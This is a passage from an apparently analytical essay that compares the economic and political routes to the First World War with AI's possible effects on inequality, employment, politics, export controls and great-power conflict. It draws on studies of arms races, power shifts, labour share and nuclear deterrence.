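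Germany had passed up much better chances to fight Russia before 1914, which suggests that fear of Russia was not enough to cause a war. Bismarck refused a preventive war in 1887, when some of his generals wanted one. In 1905 Russia had just lost to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, yet Germany did not attack. One reasonable reply is that nobody in 1905 foresaw how quickly Russia would recover, and a state has no reason to hurry until it expects to decline. But the explanation then depends on what leaders expected, and they may have been wrong. William Wohlforth, in *The Perception of Power* (1987), found that statesmen across Europe overrated Russia in the last years before the war.

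The expected losses from the war are another difficulty. If each side stood to lose a third of what was at stake, Germany's chance of winning would have had to fall by more than 67 percentage points to justify an attack. Moltke at times expected a long and exhausting war, so he should have been reluctant to attack. Attacking made sense only if German leaders thought the survival of the empire was at stake, as many of them probably did, because almost any loss is small compared with that.

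### A statistical model of growth and rivalry

German fears concern one pair of countries in the last years of peace. In *Nations in conflict*, Choucri and North (1975) tried to explain the behaviour of six powers (Britain, France, Germany, Russia, Italy and Austria-Hungary) from 1870 to 1914.

In *The Theory of Lateral Pressure*, Choucri and Agarwal (2017) define lateral pressure as a country's tendency to expand beyond its borders, peacefully or by force. They trace this tendency to people's needs. A growing population needs more food and materials, and better technology increases the amount and variety of what people want. If a country cannot meet these demands at home, its people may trade, emigrate, invent substitutes or conquer territory. When two countries expand into the same places, their interests conflict. They arm, look for allies and treat each other's moves as threats.

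The model has an equation for each stage, broadly as follows:

| What the equation explains | Main influences |
|---|---|
| Expansion, measured by colonial area | Population density, income per head, trade, military spending |
| Collisions between spheres of interest | Expansion by the country and its rivals |
| Military spending | Last year's spending, rivals' spending, growth at home, collisions |
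| Alliances | Military spending, collisions |
| Violence towards other states | Collisions, military spending, alliances, other states' violence |

Arming can both result from rivalry and cause it, so Choucri and North estimated the equations jointly as one system. They concluded that domestic growth generally had a strong influence on expansion. It also did much to explain military budgets, so a budget could keep rising without new provocation from abroad. Their book's abstract describes a spiral that "almost inevitably, results in war".

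That claim is too strong. The model covers decades in which governments settled colonial clashes by agreement, and the worst colonial rivals became allies. In a chapter of *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Population and Conflict* (Choucri 1984), North wrote more cautiously that growth in population, technology and armaments is rarely if ever the immediate cause of a war. Such growth creates the issues and arms the participants, but whether they fight depends on confrontations and the bargaining that follows.

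Pearson, Rudd and Baumann (1978), in *Critical Analysis of Two System Level Approaches to the Study of War*, boil the theory down to two formulas:

Demands = change in population × change in technology / change in resources

Lateral pressure = change in demands × change in specialized capabilities

Specialized capabilities include armies, merchant fleets and trading companies. Pearson and colleagues object that these quantities are hard to interpret once a researcher assigns numbers to them. If steel output per head represents technology and land area represents resources, then multiplying technology by population and dividing by resources gives tons of steel per acre. This does not obviously measure what people demand of their government. By this measure, Belgium was under more pressure than Germany in 1913.

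They also object that the theory leaves out leaders' choices. A large merchant fleet lets a country assert itself abroad, but also lets it buy what it needs, which might make war unnecessary. Japan badly needed raw materials in 1941, and Pearson and colleagues think it could perhaps have obtained them by economic means, or that Roosevelt could have relaxed his opposition to Japanese policy in China. The theory does not determine which course a government will choose. The theory may also fit only the great powers, since poor countries with little technology should generate little pressure but sometimes fight anyway.

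The statistics rest on only 45 yearly observations per country. Population, income and military budgets all rose for most of that period, so they would be correlated even if growth had no effect on arming. Austria-Hungary's colonial area was practically zero throughout, so that measure misses the expansion in the Balkans, which mattered most in 1914.

Jack Levy's *Domestic Politics and War* (1988) lists Choucri and North among several theorists who combined different kinds of causes but generally ignored domestic politics. This gap matters more for the inequality argument, because their model includes income per head but not its distribution, and has no measure of political division. The model therefore offers evidence that growth mattered, but no evidence against a role for inequality.

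### Power shifts and arms races

Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the idea of overtaking in *The War Ledger* (1980), measuring power by national output. They examined 20 cases between 1860 and 1975 in which the leading powers faced each other. War followed in five of the ten cases where one power was overtaking another, and in none of the other ten. The pattern is striking, but it rests on very few wars, and several of the cases belong to the same war. They also left the United States out of the comparison before 1945, which removed the largest peaceful overtaking of the period.

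Arms races have produced a longer argument. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that a country's military spending *x* responds to its rival's spending *y*:

yearly change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly the country reacts to its rival, *a* is how much the burden of its own spending holds it back, and *g* is a standing grievance. If the rival behaves the same way, adding the two equations shows that total spending changes each year by (*k* − *a*) times the total, plus a constant. When *k* is larger than *a*, the race speeds up.

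Richardson added the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary and got totals of £199 million in 1909, £205 million in 1910, £215 million in 1911, £239 million in 1912 and £289 million in 1913. The annual increases grew from about £6 million to £50 million, and they lie almost exactly on the straight line he predicted, with a slope of 0.73. But there are only four increases, and Russia's reforms and the Balkan wars could have produced the same acceleration. His equation also describes spending, not the decision to fight.

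Michael Wallace looked at what happened next in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), which covers 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Paul Diehl repeated the exercise in 1983 with stricter definitions. The table shows how many disputes ended in war:

| | After an arms race | Without an arms race |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |

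Much of the difference between Wallace's and Diehl's results comes from how they counted cases and measured arms races. Wallace treated each pair of opponents in a world war as a separate case, so the two world wars supplied most of his evidence. He also multiplied the two countries' rates of military growth, so a country arming at 30% a year against a rival arming at 3% scored about the same as two countries each arming at 9.5%. Diehl combined related cases and counted an arms race only when both sides were arming quickly. In his data, disputes are still more likely to end in war after an arms race, but only 12 disputes followed one, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

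Ten of the 13 wars Diehl examined began without an arms race, and nine of the 12 arms races did not lead to war. This agrees with the theoretical model in the doctoral thesis *Arms races and the international system*, in which an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war and can only change its probability. Even that effect is hard to establish, because governments that expect a war have good reason to arm for it.

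### How technology changes the ranking of powers

If uneven growth is dangerous, it matters how fast technology can shift power. Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, are used across the whole economy and depend on changes in other technologies. They raise output only after spreading through many industries, which takes decades. He thinks the common view, that a country rises by dominating a few new industries and collecting the profits before others catch up, is wrong even for the second industrial revolution. The usual example of that view is Germany's success in chemicals and electrical goods.

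Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain in *Engines of Power* that the large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around this arrangement.

In Ding's account, the most important case before 1914 was the American practice of making interchangeable parts with special-purpose machine tools. The practice had been developing since the 1830s and 1840s. Manufacturers used American machines in almost every branch of industry, although the machines were not always the most advanced. Technical high schools, university engineering courses and trade associations trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, which mattered more than having a few brilliant inventors. By 1913 industrial output per person was about 10% higher in the United States than in Britain, while Germany's was still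 about 25% below Britain's.

This suggests that technology usually shifts economic power slowly enough for governments to see it coming. Slow shifts should be easier to manage under the logic of the commitment problem, and Britain's concessions to the United States are a good example. Distance also helped, because an American army could not march on London and Britain had rivals closer to home.

Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to be slow too. Electricity changed communications, fortifications, submarines and fire control over several decades, and raised the output of the factories that supplied armies. Countries with a strong civilian electrical industry gained the most. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was too weak to exploit the technology widely. Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity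 generation per person until 1930.

Germany therefore had little reason to fear Russia's use of the newest technology. It feared Russia's railways, an older technology that had arrived late and was now expanding quickly with French money. A technology can take decades to change the ranking of economies and still alter a military plan within three years if a government concentrates spending on it.

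### How uneven growth relates to inequality

Uneven growth explains the timing of the war better than inequality does, since German fears of Russia increased after 1910 while inequality in Germany hardly changed. Germany would have faced a growing Russia even if German incomes had been perfectly equal. Uneven growth also explains why bargaining failed, which most versions of the inequality argument do not.

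Uneven growth could also make inequality look like a cause of war when it isn't. Suppose 100 decades of fast industrialization each carry a 10% chance of war, and 100 slow decades each carry a 2% chance. Inequality is high in 80 of the fast decades and 20 of the slow ones, but has no effect on war. The 100 unequal decades would then see 80 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.02 = 8.4 wars on average, and the 100 more equal ones only 3.6. A researcher who ignored growth would conclude that inequality more than doubles the risk. Country fixed effects would not remove this bias, because growth changes over time within each country.

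Uneven growth could explain why modern studies find more disputes in unequal countries, which is a serious worry for those studies. It is less of a worry for 1914, because industrialization did not raise inequality much. The British, whose power was declining, were probably at least as unequal as the Germans, who were gaining on them, so there is hardly any correlation for uneven growth to explain.

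The two explanations could also work together. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. One state's chance of winning will fall from 60% to 45%. Fighting now is worth 50 to that state, and a later settlement could give it as much as 55, so it can wait. Now suppose its leaders bear only 4 of the 10, because other people do the fighting and pay the taxes. War now is worth 56 to them, so they have a reason to attack. If the state were not expected to decline, the same leaders could still reach a settlement. War is unavoidable in this example only when the state expects to decline and its leaders bear little of the loss, so a study of either condition alone could miss the effect.

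Division might also make the decline itself worse, as in Ferguson's argument about German taxes, or make a rising state's promises even less credible.

But domestic division can also make leaders more afraid of war. If the leaders in the example expected a revolution and counted their own losses as 20, fighting now would be worth only 40 to them. Bethmann expected war to topple thrones, and Durnovo expected the same in Russia. Bethmann took the risk anyway, which suggests that he feared Russia more than revolution.

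## AI's effects on inequality and politics so far

AI could repeat the pattern some people see in 1870–1914 only if it made incomes or wealth more unequal and this inequality then divided people politically. By late 2026 researchers had fairly good data on AI and jobs, at least in the United States, but they knew much less about AI's effect on politics.

### How AI can narrow or widen pay gaps

AI could make pay more equal by helping the weakest workers most. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described some evidence for this in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr 2026). In an experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, then did a second round with help from AI. The AI cut average time by 40% and raised quality by 18%. The people who had done worst without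 it improved the most.

More equal output does not always mean more equal pay. Suppose a strong writer produces 10 reports a week and a weaker one produces 5, and AI raises their output to 12 and 9. If their employer pays a fixed rate per report, the stronger writer used to earn twice as much as the weaker one and now earns only a third more. But if the employer can sell only 15 reports a week, the stronger writer can produce 12 of them. The weaker writer is left with 3 and earns a quarter as much.

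The benefits also depend on who uses AI. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school degree or less. Well-paid workers may therefore gain most, but they may also have more to lose because AI is better at their kind of work.

If firms replace workers altogether, capital's share of income rises, as Dafoe expected, and few people own much capital. In Barr's figures, the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, and the richest 0.1% hold 15%. The gains could be even more concentrated if a few AI companies dominate the market. This is plausible because AI needs a lot of data and computing power, and the leading firms can use their own AI to build better AI. Barr also considers the opposite possibility, in which competition makes AI cheap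 and small firms benefit as much as large ones, but he does not predict which will happen.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. By September 2025, employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had held steady.

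Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updates this work with data to June 2026, using a simpler comparison and covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month. In the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of workers aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. This is a 19% decline relative to the rest, up from 15% in July 2025.

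Most of this happened because employers hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Total employment in the sample grew by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by 4%. Employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand whole tasks over to AI. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is a good substitute for what people learn from textbooks but not for what they learn on the job.

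The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap in youth employment growth between the occupations most and least exposed to it. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, who may have had a bad few years for other reasons. Among firms with records going back to 2018, youth employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this difference to 9 points. In the larger sample of firms with records going back to 2021, the same adjustment reduces the difference from 19 points to 6, which could easily be chance. But the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, if AI threatens graduates because it can do what they learned at university. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and the two groups of occupations had already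 moved apart for a while during the pandemic.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses national survey data to compare unemployment among 22–25-year-old graduates in the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers. Unemployment did not rise significantly, either on its own or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Official figures leave out graduates who want a job but have not started looking. Counting them adds nearly 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

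Both studies could be right, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which would lower employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. The ADP data fit this fairly well, since total employment of 22–25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. Prussian farm labourers also found other work when American grain arrived, but they moved to growing industries, so they had less reason to be disappointed than graduates who settle for worse jobs than they expected.

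Evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people than other firms.

The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, and about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% said they had gotten a promotion or other advancement because of it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But the question about lost jobs would miss most of the effect that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, because someone an employer never hired has not lost a job.

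### Wages, profits and ownership

Researchers agree less about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear effect on base pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, instead found lower pay and no effect on employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and report that after 2023 real wage growth fell by 6.7% in occupations where people use AI heavily. They put the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The size of that loss suggests they mean wages were about 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, since a 6.7% cut in the growth rate would cost each worker far less.

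Edlich and Slok found the largest losses among low earners, with declines of 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3% for service workers. Top earners showed no significant change. If this is correct, it is the most direct evidence that AI is already widening pay gaps. But a 24% loss in about two years is hard to believe, especially since less educated workers use AI the least. Nobody seems to have found the same pattern in individual pay records. Both authors work for Apollo, an investment firm.

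American workers' share of income has fallen. Phillips (2026) puts it at 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (*U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a record low of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026 (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). In September 2026, The News International's *US turns to AI productivity as worker income share hits record low* put corporate margins at a record 14.9% of GDP.

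AI cannot explain most of this decline. The labour share had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least two-thirds of the fall since 1960 came before ChatGPT. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a November 2026 speech in which Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Even so, AI may well push the labour share lower.

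AI could affect wealth sooner than wages, because share prices rise as soon as investors expect profits. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, puts the US Gini coefficient at 42 for income before redistribution, 75 for wealth and well over 90 for shares in public companies. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Many AI companies are still private, which makes it hard for ordinary savers to invest in them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote in December 2025.

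Some individual fortunes have grown enormously. In September 2026, *Fortune* put the wealth of TikTok's founder, Zhang Yiming, at $105 billion and attributed his $92 billion gain since 2019 to AI. But a few such fortunes hardly change a national Gini coefficient, and none of these figures separates AI's effect on inequality from that of other changes over the same years.

### Could almost all income go to the owners of capital?

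Most concern about AI and inequality is about what more capable systems might do. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that once machines can do all the work people do, nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines. They think Thomas Piketty was wrong that saving by the rich widened inequality in the past, but that it would do so under full automation.

Until now, capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and workers become more valuable. Allen gives a similar explanation for why British wages caught up with productivity after 1840. If robots can swing the hammers, adding more hammers no longer makes workers scarce.

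Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which describes how easily firms can replace workers with capital. In the standard model, with *K* for capital, *L* for labour and a constant *A* that depends on technology,

capital income / labour income = *A* × (*K* / *L*)^((*σ* − 1) / *σ*)

If capital receives 40% of income and capital per worker doubles, capital's new share depends on *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. The share falls to 25% if *σ* is 0.5, stays at 40% if *σ* is 1, and rises to about 49% if *σ* is 2. Ten doublings with *σ* at 2 would raise it to 96%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong evidence that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They expect AI to change that.

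If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American income Gini would rise from 42 to about 75, the current Gini for wealth. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would gain little from automation. Rich people own most of the shares. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini could reach around 95. The highest on record is 63, for South Africa in 2014. Inequality could keep growing after that, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think only a steep, worldwide tax on capital could prevent this. They do not predict when full automation will arrive.

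In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100%, because people stop adding capital once it no longer pays enough. If savers want a 4% annual return and a machine loses 10% of its value each year, the machine has to earn 14% of its price annually. If rapid AI progress raises the yearly loss to 30%, it has to earn 34%. Rapid progress therefore makes workers easier to replace but also discourages investors from buying more machines. Unless people become unable to do any useful work, the capital share approaches 100% only if returns stay above this threshold however much capital there is. Albrecht thinks the share could settle at 50%, 60% or 70% instead.

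He also thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers during the transition. As long as machines make workers more productive, a tax that discourages buying machines lowers wages. Trammell and Patel's tax is meant for a world where machines no longer do this, so part of the disagreement is about how long the transition would last. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people in such debates often leave their key assumptions unstated.

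Albrecht's objection does little to reassure anyone worried about politics. A rise in capital's share to 70% would be larger than any in the countries that went to war in 1914, and larger than the one Allen found in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. But both essays are about what would follow from certain assumptions, and neither shows that the rise has begun.

Full automation could also widen the gaps between countries, the danger UNDP emphasizes. For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment could make their many workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this advantage disappears if machines can replace workers. The gaps between countries would then stay roughly as wide as the initial gaps in capital per person, except where countries have something that AI needs, such as cheap energy. This would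 slow the rise of poorer powers, whatever happened to inequality within them.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) describes a more extreme scenario, in which AI companies in the United States and China absorb much of the world economy, with their governments as partners. Carvalho argues that throughout history, elites have needed other people to work, invent and fight. If machines could do all of this, elites would have less reason to pay for schools or a basic income. The spread of electricity in Sweden, by contrast, gave workers more power to strike. Carvalho presents his scenario as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

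### How voters and politicians have reacted

Studies of earlier shocks give some reason to expect a political reaction to AI. Before 2025, researchers found that in several countries, places exposed to industrial robots or Chinese imports had moved towards nationalist parties. By contrast, Prussian counties that faced competition from American grain before 1914 did not detectably move to the right.

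It is odd that people who lose income vote for parties that often oppose more generous welfare. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) suggests that people lose more than money when a machine replaces them. Work can also give them purpose, company and social standing, which benefit payments do not replace. Jacobs, who works at Google DeepMind, tested this with the company's support by surveying 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, and one in five workers said they would stay in their job even if offered 120% of their salary to leave.

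Workers who cared mainly about pay were the most negative about AI's effect on politics, the most supportive of redistribution, and the most eager to tear down existing political institutions. But expecting AI to damage jobs in their own industry made a larger difference among people who valued work for other reasons. In that group, those who expected such damage were much more pessimistic about politics and more likely to call the system "rigged". If that expectation caused their political views, compensation alone might not prevent a backlash. But someone who is pessimistic in general could easily expect the worst from both AI and politicians. The survey also asked about fears, at a time when few people had lost a job to AI.

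Politicians have so far shown little interest in compensation. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and used a language model to classify those about AI and work. Even in 2026 these were fewer than 1% of all speeches. The responses that politicians proposed were as follows:

| Proposed response | Share of mentions |
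|---|---|
| Encouraging and investing in AI | 55.2% |
| Regulating or restricting it | 21.8% |
| Training workers | 20.6% |
| Compensating workers | 2.3% |

The radical left was the most hostile to AI at work. Radical-right parties mostly joined the mainstream right in supporting its adoption, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for them. So AI has not yet become a nationalist grievance in parliament. It could still help nationalist parties, because workers whose prospects AI has damaged may respond to speeches about immigration or national decline that never mention AI. Chueri and Törnberg note that radical-right parties have good reason to present insecurity in these terms, but their method would not count such speeches. These parties may also support AI because they want their country to control its own technology, a nationalist motive that does not depend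 on job losses.

The people most exposed to AI also differ from those whom robots and imports hurt. Earlier automation mainly replaced routine work in the middle of the pay scale, while AI can do much of what young graduates do. These graduates are more like the frustrated would-be elites in Turchin's theory than like factory workers, so the turn to nationalist parties after earlier shocks may be a poor guide to how they will vote. Graduate unemployment has not clearly risen so far, which suggests that few of them have been shut out of work altogether.

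No study published by early December 2026 appears to link exposure to AI with people's views on war or foreign rivals. None of the political questions in Jacobs's survey was about foreign policy, and Chueri and Törnberg looked only at speeches about work. Researchers could test for a link fairly easily by telling a random half of their respondents that AI is likely to replace their job, then asking everyone whether they support tariffs, higher military spending or the use of force against a rival.

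The results might well depend on whom people blame. Workers who lost their jobs to Chinese imports could blame China. An American who loses a job to an American company's AI has no obvious foreign country to blame, but a French or Indian worker could blame the United States. Any government could also tell its voters that they must accept job losses or fall behind a rival.

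## Conditions under which AI would repeat or break the pattern

Each route from industrial change to war before 1914 depended on particular conditions. Cheap grain, for example, might have radicalized many more Prussians if they had been unable to find other work. AI could repeat one part of the pattern and break another, depending on which conditions still hold.

### Where displaced workers could go

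Prussian farm workers found factory jobs by moving to growing cities. Americans have moved much less in response to recent trade shocks, and moving may not help much against AI, because AI affects the same occupations everywhere, whereas grain imports hurt particular counties. Many of the graduates AI threatens also already live in big cities.

The alternative is to change occupation, which can take years of training or mean a lasting cut in pay. In China, the household registration system is a further obstacle because it limits newcomers' access to schools and other public services in many cities.

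Most young Americans still seem to find work, though perhaps worse work than they expected. A useful test would compare graduates' pay three years after university with what earlier graduates in the same subjects earned at that stage. If pay has not fallen, the buffer that protected Prussia is still working.

Unions were the other buffer. Their power comes from being able to stop production. A strike that halts output worth 100 a day gives the owner a strong reason to settle, but if machines can keep 70 of that going, the owner loses only 30. Electricity strengthened Swedish workers by increasing demand for their labour, and AI could weaken workers by reducing it.

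Hollywood's writers won limits on studios' use of AI after a long strike in 2023, but the studios still needed writers. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and China allows no independent unions. Union strength matters for foreign policy as well as wages. Before 1914, German unions helped turn discontent into votes for a party that mostly opposed the arms race. Discontented workers without unions might follow a nationalist movement instead.

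### AI profits and foreign assets

According to the Hobson thesis, the rich invest their surplus savings abroad and governments arm to protect those investments. AI may well make the rich richer, but for now it gives them good reasons to invest at home. In the earlier example from Hauner and colleagues' model, savers invested 5 of their 10 units of savings abroad. If AI raised all domestic returns by one percentage point, they would invest only 2.5 abroad. AI would then have to double total savings to bring foreign investment back to 5.

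The United States also differs from Britain, France and Germany in 1913 because it is a net borrower. Foreigners own more there than Americans own abroad. China is a net lender, but its government and state banks hold much of what it owns abroad. Hauner and colleagues do not think their model applies directly to present geopolitics.

AI does make countries depend on foreign supplies. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and the United States helps to arm. As Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. The US government cares much more about the supply of chips than about dividends from the factories, so Taiwan's chips are more like the grain Britain imported before 1914 than the foreign bonds it held.

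Conquering Taiwan would be a poor way to get its chips, because its factories rely on foreign machines, software and materials. A government might still blockade Taiwan or destroy the factories to deny chips to a rival. Mines that supply the minerals for electronics are easier to control by force than chip factories, as Frieden's argument suggests.

The Hobson thesis would become more relevant if American investors built up large holdings of data centres and mines abroad and their government promised to defend them. American companies have begun building large data centres in the Gulf states, where the United States already has military bases.

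### Fighting with fewer soldiers

The great powers fought the First World War with millions of conscripts, so ordinary families bore much of the burden. Drones and other automated forces could let a government fight with far fewer people. Caverley argues that poorer voters may support a war if the rich pay for it and few people die, and this argument might apply to a war fought with automated forces.

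Automated forces could also remove a restraint on war that inequality itself seems to create. Anderson and colleagues found that people in very unequal countries are less willing to fight, but a government that fights mostly with machines needs fewer loyal soldiers, so division at home would do less to hold it back.

Fewer deaths also mean smaller losses from war, which narrows the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. In the earlier example of two equally strong states and a prize worth 100, cutting each side's losses from 10 to 4 would shrink the range from 40–60 to 46–54. A deal would still be possible, but a smaller misjudgement could prevent it. A declining state would have a reason to attack if waiting lowered its chance of winning by more than 8 percentage points, rather than 20.

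There is little evidence that robots make war more popular. The RAND doctoral dissertation *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023) found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russians' support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments had the most influence. But Russians may answer such questions cautiously because their government is authoritarian, and that government doesn't need their approval to fight.

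Leaders may also wrongly expect new technology to bring an easy victory. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) argues that American air power failed against Iran even with AI's help. A war between the United States and China would be far more damaging because it would endanger fleets, satellites and trade, even if few soldiers took part. Automated forces therefore seem more likely to encourage attacks on weaker states than wars between great powers.

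A small number of people still decide whether to go to war. In the United States, only Congress can declare war, but it last did so in 1942, and presidents have since ordered many military operations on their own authority. The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. In China, Xi Jinping chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Harrison describes the leaders of 1914 as unaccountable rulers meeting in secret. That description fits China's leaders fairly well, but it fits American presidents less well because they face courts, elections and a Congress that controls spending.

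Leaders might want a conflict abroad to distract people from AI's effects at home. RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak include this among six ways that AI could lead to war. This motive was weak in Germany in 1914, the case historians can check best, because the chancellor expected war to bring revolution. To act on this motive, a leader would have to believe that a war would be short and would unite the country. One warning sign would be a government blaming a foreign rival for job losses and then issuing ultimatums.

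### Export controls and economic losers

In Mulligan's account, France used loans to pressure other countries before 1914, and the governments that lost out turned to armaments and force. Chips now give governments a similar way to apply pressure. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China, and in 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons.

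Russia fits the description of a desperate loser better than China, because it is a nuclear power with a much smaller economy and little advanced chip production. China does not seem to fit it, since it is the world's largest manufacturer and is building its own chip industry. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

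Tighter export controls on chips could slow China's military progress and make American leaders less afraid of being overtaken. But they could also leave China with less to lose from a war over Taiwan. While China depends on Taiwanese chips, such a war would cut off its own supply. If controls have already cut off that supply, this reason for restraint disappears. Austria-Hungary and Serbia similarly had little trade left to protect by 1914, partly because of their dispute over livestock.

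In Monteiro and Debs's theory, a state may also fight if a stronger one is holding back its growth. Leaders' expectations may therefore matter more than current trade figures. A government that thinks it can eventually buy or build what it needs has a reason to wait. A more worrying sign would be officials starting to say that time was running out while their country stockpiled fuel, food and chips.

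### How quickly AI could change the balance of power

Between 1871 and 1913 Germany's economy overtook Britain's by growing only about one percentage point a year faster. If AI let one country's economy gain 10% a year on a rival's, the same change would take less than five years.

Ding's history of earlier technologies suggests that AI will spread much more slowly than that. But AI might speed up AI research itself, which electricity could not do for electrical research. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half thought that once machines outperformed people at most tasks, there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change what an army can do.

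AI could change the military balance before it changes the whole economy. Russia's railways threatened Germany's war plan while Russian industry was still far behind Germany's. A system that could reliably find submarines might have a similar effect today.

Governments would also find it hard to tell who was ahead. Military attachés before 1914 could count divisions and railway lines, but nobody can count AI capability, and tests of it are often unreliable. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could therefore both expect to win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had compromised its systems.

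*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were about to gain a decisive advantage from AI. It concludes that reassurance would be difficult if the rivals were very confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and use it against them. If they were less sure, which the paper considers more realistic, restraint might keep their fears below the point at which they would attack. AI might help by making arms control agreements easier to monitor. In 1914 Russia had no convincing way to promise that it would leave Germany alone once the new Russian railways were ready.

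The most useful signs of danger would be a growing gap between the best American and Chinese systems, and successful tests of AI for finding submarines or stopping missiles. A gap that opened and closed within a few months would be less dangerous, because neither side would have much time to exploit it. Some analysts expect espionage to close gaps this quickly.

### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear deterrence is the biggest difference from 1914. Suppose a declining state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100. It would lose 10 in an ordinary war and another 1,000 if its rival retaliated with nuclear weapons. If the chance of retaliation is 1%, fighting is worth 50 − 10 − 10 = 30, and the state may still attack if it expects to get less than 30 later. At 4%, fighting is worth 50 − 10 − 40 = 0. If the chance is any higher, the state would do better to give up the whole prize than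 to fight, however fast its rival is growing.

AI could weaken deterrence by making retaliation seem less likely. Some analysts fear it will help a state destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. Leaders might also believe that a rival with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would end their state's existence. They would then see much more at stake and might accept a higher risk of nuclear war.

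Fearon doubts that AI could overcome deterrence. In his contribution to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to defeat. AI can help states hide weapons as well as find them. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception, and similar methods might disguise missile launchers.

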